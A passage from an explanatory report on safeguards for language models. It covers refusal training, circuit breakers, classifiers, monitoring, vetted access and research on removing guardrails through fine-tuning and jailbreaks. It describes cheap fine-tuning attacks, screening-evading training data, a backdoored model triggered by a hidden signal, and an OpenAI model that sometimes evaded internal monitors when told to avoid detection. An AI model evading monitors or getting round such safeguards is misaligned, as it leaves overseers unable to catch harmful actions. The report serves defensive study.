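A working circuit breaker scrambles a harmful answer even after the model starts to give it. For users who can only send requests, this comes close to removing the capability, but someone with access to the weights can undo the scrambling with further training. Whether the guardrail counts as restricting capability therefore depends on the user's level of access.

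### Training against simulated tampering

The techniques so far protect a model that nobody alters. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build a guardrail that would also survive fine-tuning, by having the developer play the attacker during training. Their method works like this:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary guardrail, such as unlearning or refusal training.
2. The training procedure simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove the guardrail.
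3. It measures how much of the guardrail is left after the attack.
4. It adjusts the weights the model had before the attack, so that the same attack would achieve less, and corrects any loss of general ability.
5. It repeats the cycle with other attacks.

As a formula, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimise λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

Here, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks in the training set. L_TR is measured on a collection of dangerous material, D_TR, and is low when the guardrail has survived. L_retain is measured on harmless material, D_retain, and is low when the model still performs well on it. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Without L_retain, the easiest solution would be to overwrite the model with noise, which would prevent tampering but also make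 the model useless.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker could succeed simply by training for longer. Training for high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its guesses over the possible next words, worked better. It kept the simulated attacker's model uncertain for the whole attack.

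The method assumes an attacker with limited computing power, for example enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. It isn't meant to stop someone who can use a large share of the computing power that pretraining took, since that person could train a model without guardrails. Within these limits, Tamirisa and colleagues tested up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training, and reported resistance over hundreds of steps.

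Independent testing by Hossain and colleagues was less encouraging. The 21 models they examined included released models with circuit breakers and with this tamper-resistant training. For every one of them, they found at least one form of tampering that brought back harmful answers and lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. They concentrated on refusals, so their result is weaker evidence about guardrails that restrict knowledge.

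### Classifiers on requests and answers

A provider can also leave the model as it is and screen what goes in and comes out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how this works for cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September 2026. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier, itself a language model, which combines its own assessment with the probe's to determine whether to block the conversation.

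To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and added variations that imitated the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then ran automated attacks against the classifiers and trained them on those attempts too. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because these would allow large-scale abuse.

A system can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A user with an innocent question then gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none, which matters because most of the people a classifier blocks may be innocent.

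Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95
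- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Although the classifier passes 99.9% of harmless requests, more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. It also lets five harmful requests through. If every request came from a different person and the provider closed the account behind each blocked one, it would shut out about 105 innocent people for every guilty one. Making the classifier stricter might catch some of the remaining five, but it would also block more harmless requests than the current 10,000.

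Providers therefore put a lot of work into reducing false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than the previous ones, which would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the example to 4,000. Part of the improvement came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, a task its predecessor's safeguards often blocked.

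Adding a second layer reduces the number of harmful requests that get through, but how much it helps depends on whether both layers miss the same requests. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and the model's trained refusals miss 20% (these figures are invented). Either layer can stop a request on its own, so only requests that both layers miss get through.

- If the misses are independent: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so 1% get through
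- If the refusals miss everything that the classifier misses: 5% get through

Out of 100 harmful requests, one gets through if the refusals and the classifier fail independently, and five get through if the refusals catch nothing the classifier misses. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Two layers that learned from similar examples are likely to miss some of the same requests, and a determined attacker will look for those requests. Multiplying the miss rates may be reasonable for careless misuse, but it is too optimistic for a determined attacker.

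The multiplication also doesn't apply to a probe followed by a classifier, because a request that the probe passes never reaches the classifier. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the classifier confirms 97% of those, together they stop about 95%, less than either rate. But false alarms also fall. If the probe flags 2% of harmless requests and the classifier wrongly confirms 5% of those, the system blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests, and the compute-intensive classifier has to process only about 2% of the traffic.

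If a classifier runs on the provider's servers, only the provider can remove it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

### Monitoring and closing accounts

A person can spread a harmful project over many conversations, none of which looks alarming by itself. Monitoring compares activity over a longer period, often after the model has answered. OpenAI says its safeguards now handle context from several conversations better, and that its monitoring considers more context for high-risk users. A provider that finds misuse can close the account, alert the authorities, or make the model refuse more of that user's requests.

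This requires records, and many companies do not want a supplier to keep theirs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' retention for customers of its most capable models, so that Anthropic can monitor for safety. Under a new arrangement, customers will store the records in their own cloud while automated monitoring runs on them. Anthropic says the customer will also do any human review by default. This should work reasonably well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it seems weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model.

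Closing an account also does little to stop someone who has many. Anthropic describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts for distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The trained model gains some of the stronger model's capability but may have none of its guardrails. Distillation can therefore copy a capability out of a closed system without anyone stealing the weights.

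Some monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. OpenAI uses them whenever Astra works with tools, mainly to catch unauthorised actions. The company found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating reasoning. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

### Screening customers' fine-tuning jobs

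When a customer submits examples to fine-tune a closed model, the provider can check them with a classifier and reject the job if they are harmful. It can also mix in examples of safe behaviour or add a term to the training objective that discourages the model from losing its refusals. After fine-tuning, the provider can test the model and repair it with more safety training or by editing selected weights.

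Screening the training examples is not enough. Hossain and colleagues point to research in which people wrote training data that passed a provider's screening and still made the model behave harmfully. Harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and it contains nothing for screening to reject. The checks on the finished model and the classifiers that continue to screen its traffic therefore matter more. Only the provider can remove any of these protections.

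### One Anthropic model under two names

A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may ask the same question about a software flaw, and a classifier cannot tell them apart from the wording. A provider can instead check who is asking. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) stated that neither the company nor, to Anthropic's knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities, so the company was giving access only to chosen organisations.

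Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released on 1 September 2026, extend this approach. They are the same model, with what Anthropic calls "identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable, which has the stricter classifiers. Mythos has looser ones for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly.

Fable is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Its classifiers redirect requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), to test a system by breaking into it, or to look for flaws in compiled software, the form that computers run. Anthropic treats source code and compiled software differently because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. In biology, Fable answers elementary and medical questions but passes research and development questions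 to an Opus model.

Guardrails can greatly limit what a user gets from a model. In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, to turn known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but does little better than Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity tasks, because its classifiers pass those tasks to Opus 4.8. Since the two models differ only in access, a thief who copied the weights would get the abilities of Mythos.

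At launch, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic runs one verification programme for security professionals and another, developed with the US government, for life scientists. Business customers can also have Mythos scan their code and suggest repairs through a separate product, which gives them some of the benefit without unrestricted access to the model. The cybersecurity programme did not cover Mythos when 5.1 came out, but Anthropic has since extended it and divided it into three access levels. The successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one underlying model with different safeguards.

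### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found two unknown flaws in Google's browser engine and used them in an attack.

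OpenAI made Astra publicly available from 3 September but limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Approved defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of the Daybreak programme.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) announced two tiers of access to Daybreak. According to CyberScoop, Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol with lower safeguards for work such as finding flaws and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained further to find and exploit flaws and less likely to refuse. Anthropic gives vetted users the same weights as everyone else with different filters, while OpenAI gives Daybreak Red users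 a different model.

Everyone else depends on the layers described above. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring would have had to catch the rest, about one request in 12. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work at first, including defensive security.

Vetting does not rule out misuse, because an approved organisation may employ someone who abuses the access or have its passwords stolen by someone who will. Vetting also excludes people who have good reasons for access but no credentials, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. The companies' pages describe who is supposed to have access, but outsiders cannot easily check how carefully either company chooses.

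### The techniques side by side

In the table, "access" means that a guardrail limits who can use a capability, or for what, and leaves the capability itself alone.

| Technique | Stage | What it restricts | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Capability | Yes, though someone can supply or teach the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | After pretraining | Propensity | It stays in the weights, but a little fine-tuning can remove it |
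| Unlearning | After pretraining | Capability, if the knowledge has really gone | It stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can often reverse it |
| Circuit breaking | After pretraining | Capability, for people who can only send requests | It stays in the weights, but tampering can undo it |
| Training against simulated tampering | After pretraining | Whatever the underlying guardrail restricts | It is meant to, but only against limited attacks, and independent tests have defeated it |
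| Classifiers on requests and answers | During use | Access | No |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | During and after use | Access | No |
| Screening of fine-tuning jobs | When a customer alters the model | Access to the means of changing the weights | No |
| Vetted access | Before use | Access | No |

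## Theory: why safety training can be undone and filters can miss

A few fine-tuning steps can undo a model's refusal training. Researchers have offered several explanations for this, and related ones for why jailbreaks work and filters miss harmful content. Some rest on experiments with models small enough to analyze in detail, and others are theorems that apply only when their assumptions hold.

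### A thin layer over the old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only covers it. They use "wrapper" to mean a small change that redirects an ability but leaves it in place. If the pretrained model computes f(x), a fine-tuned model with wrapper g computes g(f(x)), which still includes f.

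In one experiment, researchers pretrained small models mainly to count the letter a in strings, then fine-tuned them to count b. When the fine-tuning strings were constructed so that each contained exactly one more b than a, a model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one, and this is roughly what the models learned. Deleting 5 to 15 of the network's units restored much of the old ability. A simple detector could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's internal activity.

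The researchers then pretrained models to write short children's stories with features such as plot twists, and fine-tuned them to leave twists out. In one version, twists fell to 12% of stories, the same share as in a comparison model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of further training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%. This gap suggests that the ability to write twists had survived the fine-tuning.

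This supports the idea that refusal training changes propensity more than capability, but the evidence comes from plot twists, which are very different from virology. The result also depends on light fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues changed the weights in much smaller steps than pretraining uses, and larger steps sometimes did alter the original calculation. Light fine-tuning therefore tends to produce a wrapper. Heavier training might change more than the wrapper, though probably at some risk to the model's other abilities.

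### The first few words of an answer

Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases. When researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers started with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes these opening words. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a model writes its answer one token at a time.

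To measure the depth of the training, they took harmful requests with harmful answers already written. They compared how the safety-trained model and its base model would continue from each position in the answer. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of drift that refusal training penalises, taken here one position at a time:

D_k = Σ p_k(v) · log( p_k(v) / q_k(v) ), summed over every possible next token v

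Here p_k(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v at position k, and q_k(v) is the base model's probability for the same token. Suppose only two continuations are possible. If the safety-trained model refuses with 95% probability and the base model with 5%, the divergence is about 2.65. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, it is about 0.02.

Qi and colleagues found that the divergence between the trained and base models was far higher over the first few tokens than later, in both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the base model would. The opening words also strongly affected the base models. The Llama base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but when the researchers made its answers begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

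The way developers train refusals helps explain this. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. Reinforcement learning uses the chatbot's own answers, and once those reliably open with a refusal, few have a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what follows one. Fine-tuning can then weaken safety a lot by changing only the opening, and Qi and colleagues found that it changed the first few tokens most.

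Safety training is often shallow, but it doesn't have to be. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models harder to jailbreak. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses unsafe words throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

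A model's internal activity may also contain more information than its answers do. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on. These signs were much clearer at special markers that the researchers inserted than at the words of the answer. A probe that reads internal activity might therefore catch a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse.

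### Why the old behaviour comes back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses data compression to explain why old behaviour returns. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones. A word with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict its data therefore amounts to training it to compress that data.

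A model has limited room, and it compresses best overall by fitting the largest dataset most closely. Suppose that a model has learned from a huge pretraining dataset of size N₁ and a much smaller safety dataset of size N₂. Someone then adds a third dataset, smaller still. The model's fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, and the theorem relates the two rates:

rate of loss on the safety data ≈ (N₁ / N₂) × rate of loss on the pretraining data

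The sign ≈ means equal up to an unspecified constant factor. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the safety dataset, the fit to the safety data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The theorem holds even if the third dataset is harmless, which is consistent with harmless fine-tuning weakening refusals.

The proof treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, which gives recent data disproportionate influence. Without that influence, a small safety dataset would hardly change the model. The proof also assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

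Their experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't test its exact ratio. They saved models at successive stages of fine-tuning, then compared training a later version towards an earlier one with training an earlier version towards a later one. Training backwards produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although in one the difference was tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Models that had seen more safe examples also lost their safety faster when trained on unsafe ones, and the initial drop in safety was steeper in larger models.

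If models do drift back towards pretraining, the contents of the pretraining data matter. Ji and colleagues think that cleaning those data would help but would be too expensive. Their argument also suggests that a bias corrected in the pretraining data should stay corrected longer than one corrected by fine-tuning, though they did not test this.

### Rare behaviour can still be elicited

A jailbreak leaves the weights alone, so it needs a different explanation. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

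P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good

The weight w is the bad source's share before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt changes the shares because what the model writes next depends on the text so far. Let d measure how different the two sources are. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in that source's favour by about e^d. After n such sentences, the odds have grown from about w to about w · e^(dn), so the two sources have equal shares when n = log(1/w) / d.

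The theorem makes this exact. It scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative level γ. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and its length in sentences is

n = (1/d) · ( log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

Wolf and colleagues estimated w and d on Llama models. With ε = 0.01, the ends of their ranges give these lengths:

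| Bad source's starting share, w | Sentences needed if d = 5 | Sentences needed if d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 66 million | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 11 trillion | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Making the bad behaviour about 160,000 times rarer adds at most 2.4 sentences to the prompt needed to trigger it. If a provider generates 100 answers and picks the best-behaved one, that adds less than one sentence. Fixed instructions placed before every conversation do more, because the prompt needed grows in proportion to their length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail.

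The theory makes the strong assumptions that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. The estimates come from two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, neither of which is much like helping with a weapon. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned another model to imitate it. With that substitute, Llama 2 13B chat turned to the bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction.

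The theorem also requires w to be greater than zero. Under the refusal-training objective, compliance becomes rarer but never impossible, so the theorem could apply to a model that has only refusal training. If a behaviour is absent, the formula gives an infinite prompt length, and the theorem does not guarantee that any prompt will produce the behaviour. This favours removing knowledge over discouraging its use, provided the removal is complete.

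### What a weaker filter can miss

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that screening prompts cannot protect every possible model. The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve in less than a set time. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model has a source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The result applies to filters that can learn by querying the model but cannot inspect its weights or internal activity.

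Another theorem applies to filters on answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. It matters only where harm is hard to judge from the answer alone. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Instructions for making a nerve agent are probably easier to recognise as harmful.

Both theorems prove that some model defeats the filters, which is a much weaker claim than that every model does. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when someone stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had once seemed only theoretical. That example is a good reason to avoid overconfidence, but it doesn't show that such a model is likely. The theorems are most worrying for a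 company that deploys a model it did not train and has no reason to trust.

The result also doesn't cover some filters in use, such as Anthropic's cybersecurity probe, which reads the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot make a system safe. An imperfect filter can still stop most of the harmful requests people actually send.

### Can anyone guarantee resistance to fine-tuning?

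A developer who releases a model's weights would like proof that undoing its guardrails takes at least a certain amount of training. Two results from 2026 limit what such a proof could be based on.

One defence is to make further training slow. Training has to take tiny steps where the error curves sharply, or it will overshoot. A developer can rewrite the weights to make this curvature enormous without changing the model's answers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a defence in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, and it stopped ordinary fine-tuning in their tests. They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can cancel it by enlarging the model.

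If the defender has multiplied the relevant quantity by M, an attacker can reduce that factor to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times as large. If M is one million, tripling the model's size reduces the factor to 100, and making it six times as large reduces it to 10. The defender can keep raising M, but the model size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M. The researchers argue that, under standard assumptions about how networks behave, the same limit applies to any defence that works by slowing training.

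Another approach is to show that the model contains no harmful information. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this does not guarantee that the model resists tampering either. One of their examples is a model with a single weight, a, that answers a · x when the correct answer is x, which is either 1 or −1. With a = 0, the answer is always 0 and reveals nothing about x. But the error is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

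They also re-examined the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data. They rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged, then trained it on hazardous biology questions. It reached 69.3% on those questions, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the rewriting, it reached 58.5%.

The paper calls the filtered model's apparent resistance an artefact of how its weights were written, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. On questions excluded from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, and the comparison rests on three short runs. Elsewhere, the paper more carefully describes its result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering.

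Neither result rules out every guarantee, and the October paper points to work on guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about the attack. For now, defences mostly delay attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a defence that slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and strengthening its resistance somewhat reduced the model's general performance. Under the strongest attacks, models protected by two earlier defences, including the tamper-resistant training of Tamirisa and colleagues, ended up about as harmful as the model protected by this one. The paper suggests that current defences for open-weight models share a limit.

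### What a worst case means for a real attacker

A worst-case theorem shows that a failure exists, but an attacker still has to find it. That step is small for Wolf and colleagues' result, because their proof also shows how to build the prompt and the method worked on a real model. However, a prompt full of text typical of bad behaviour is exactly what a classifier is built to detect. Ball and colleagues show that a harmful prompt can in principle be indistinguishable from an innocent one, but nobody has shown that such prompts are easy to create for the models people use.

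Guardrails may therefore work well enough if attacks are expensive or providers notice them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of a person's attempts to get past a guardrail succeed, and that each failure has a 10% chance of making the provider close the account. The person then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Without detection, they could keep trying until an attempt worked. A group with 30 accounts would have about a 94% chance of at least one success, so detection works much better against a casual user than an organised group.

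Detection offers little protection once the weights are public, but making guardrails harder to remove may still help. In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues distinguish between preventing accidental misuse and stopping motivated attackers, who vary in skill and budget. Slowing down fine-tuning can be worthwhile for preventing accidents even if it fails to stop attackers. But a skilled person who removes a guardrail can publish the altered model, and others can then download it without having to remove the guardrail themselves. The guardrail therefore has to be too hard to remove for the most capable person willing to share the result, not just for the average user.

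## Experiments: what further training does to guardrails

Further training can make a model both more willing to give harmful answers and better at giving them. Researchers have to test for each effect separately.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little training it takes to remove refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers graded 5.

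| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| A first set of harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| A second set of harmless instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening did not stop it. The harmless instructions weakened refusals less than the harmful examples did. The researchers also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, which passed every screening tool they tried. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on these still raised the share of its answers that got the worst grade from 0% to 87.3%.

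Training on harmless data weakened some refusals more than others. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers' safety examples may cover these subjects less well, though the cause could also be in the pretraining data.

A provider can reduce the damage by adding safety examples to a customer's data. When the researchers mixed 100 of them with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model can miss harmful behavior. The researchers built a version that answered 4.2% of the test requests harmfully, but 63.3% when the requests contained a hidden signal.

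Both models are several generations old, and the researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, so the exact rates are weak evidence of what a provider's fine-tuning service would allow today. Tests on newer open-weight models, where no provider can intervene, have had similar results.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, but have tested them with different attacks and measures of harm. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to test models in the same way. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to about 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

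The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on these 21 models. Two involve fine-tuning on harmless data, as a business might do, and six involve fine-tuning on harmful data. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers made 40 attempts with different settings, or 7,560 attempts in total, and kept the most harmful result that met their conditions.

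An automated grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, giving high scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. A result counted only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10% of its original value. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to stay at 40.5% or above.

When the researchers set that rule aside and looked only for the most harmful answers, fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%. The rule relies on a single test, but that test seems a reasonable guide to other abilities. When scores on it fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding did too in 79% to 89% of cases.

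Every model's worst harmfulness score exceeded 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker would not need to find the best method, because all six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Fine-tuning on harmless data had a smaller effect and gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average score of 0.35. That is probably still higher than a typical business would see, since the researchers searched for the settings that did the most damage.

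A high final score can also reflect weak guardrails at the start. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after, so tampering accounts for less than a third of its final score.

In a more limited set of tests, larger models resisted tampering no better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Under the most effective tampering method overall, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. All these models are small by current standards; DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025, has 671 billion weights.

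The harmfulness score combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answer. After tampering, the Llama models trained to follow instructions scored higher than their base models because they gave better answers, although both refused about equally often. In the Qwen3 family, the models trained to follow instructions scored lower than their base models, partly because they still refused more often.

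TamperBench is strong evidence that people can cheaply remove a model's refusals while keeping most of its general ability. It is much weaker evidence that the altered model would help someone cause serious harm. An automated grader can assess whether instructions sound specific and convincing, but not whether they would work, and nobody tried to carry them out. Small models may also know too little to be of much use.

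### Models with added defences

Added defences made little difference in the same tests. A variant of circuit breaking lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst score only from 0.88 to 0.87. It did somewhat better against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

The tamper-resistant training of Tamirisa and colleagues brought the worst score down to about 0.76, but it also greatly lowered the model's score on the general test. Before any tampering, the defended model scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. About 8 points of the difference came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only marginal success at protecting refusals. Their main aim was to keep dangerous knowledge inaccessible, which TamperBench did not test.

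A released model might be a poor example of its method, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights, which gave them another 21 defended models to attack. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. With four others, the harmfulness scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.04 of their undefended scores. The method of Tamirisa and colleagues reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

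The researchers then tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful and training was short. This helped considerably in some cases. One defence reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored at least 0.82.

A defence that works only when 2% of the training data is harmful could still be useful. A company might overlook that much harmful data in its own training set, and a provider's screening might miss that much in a customer's. But the defence wouldn't stop someone who has the model's weights, because they can train it entirely on harmful examples.

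### Why defences look stronger to their inventors

Developers of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers test them, even the best withstand only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues take this comparison from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of safeguards for open-weight models.

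Some of the gap comes from chance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the method of Tamirisa and colleagues and another called representation noising, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. The inventors of representation noising had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

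Qi and colleagues used the same model, software, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples and repeated the attack five times. At two of the settings they tried, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Without the shuffling, they reproduced the inventors' published result, so that result was accurate, but only for one particular order of the examples.

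An attacker with the weights can keep trying and needs only one success. If each run has a probability p of breaking the defence, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 20% chance of breaking a defence (p = 0.2). An attacker who makes five runs then has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of breaking it at least once.

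*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the defence of that name, reports that the results depend heavily on the settings and on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. The defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one seed, but the same attack broke it after a single pass with another.

The choice of random seed can change which defence looks better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, representation noising had a harmfulness score of 15.7 with the first seed, lower and therefore better than the newer defence's 27.5. With two more seeds, representation noising scored 44.4 and 36.9, while the newer defence stayed below 25. Across all three seeds, the newer defence was better on average.

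Qi and colleagues found that other small changes could also make a defence fail, whether using different software for the same training, adjusting the training settings slightly or changing the format of the test questions. A developer who runs one version of each attack can easily miss all of these weaknesses without intending to mislead anybody.

Inventors of defences can also claim more than they have shown. Qi and colleagues cite a claim that Tamirisa and colleagues' method resists up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Tamirisa and colleagues claim hundreds of steps in the abstract of the published version, a figure much closer to what outside testers have found for the best defences.

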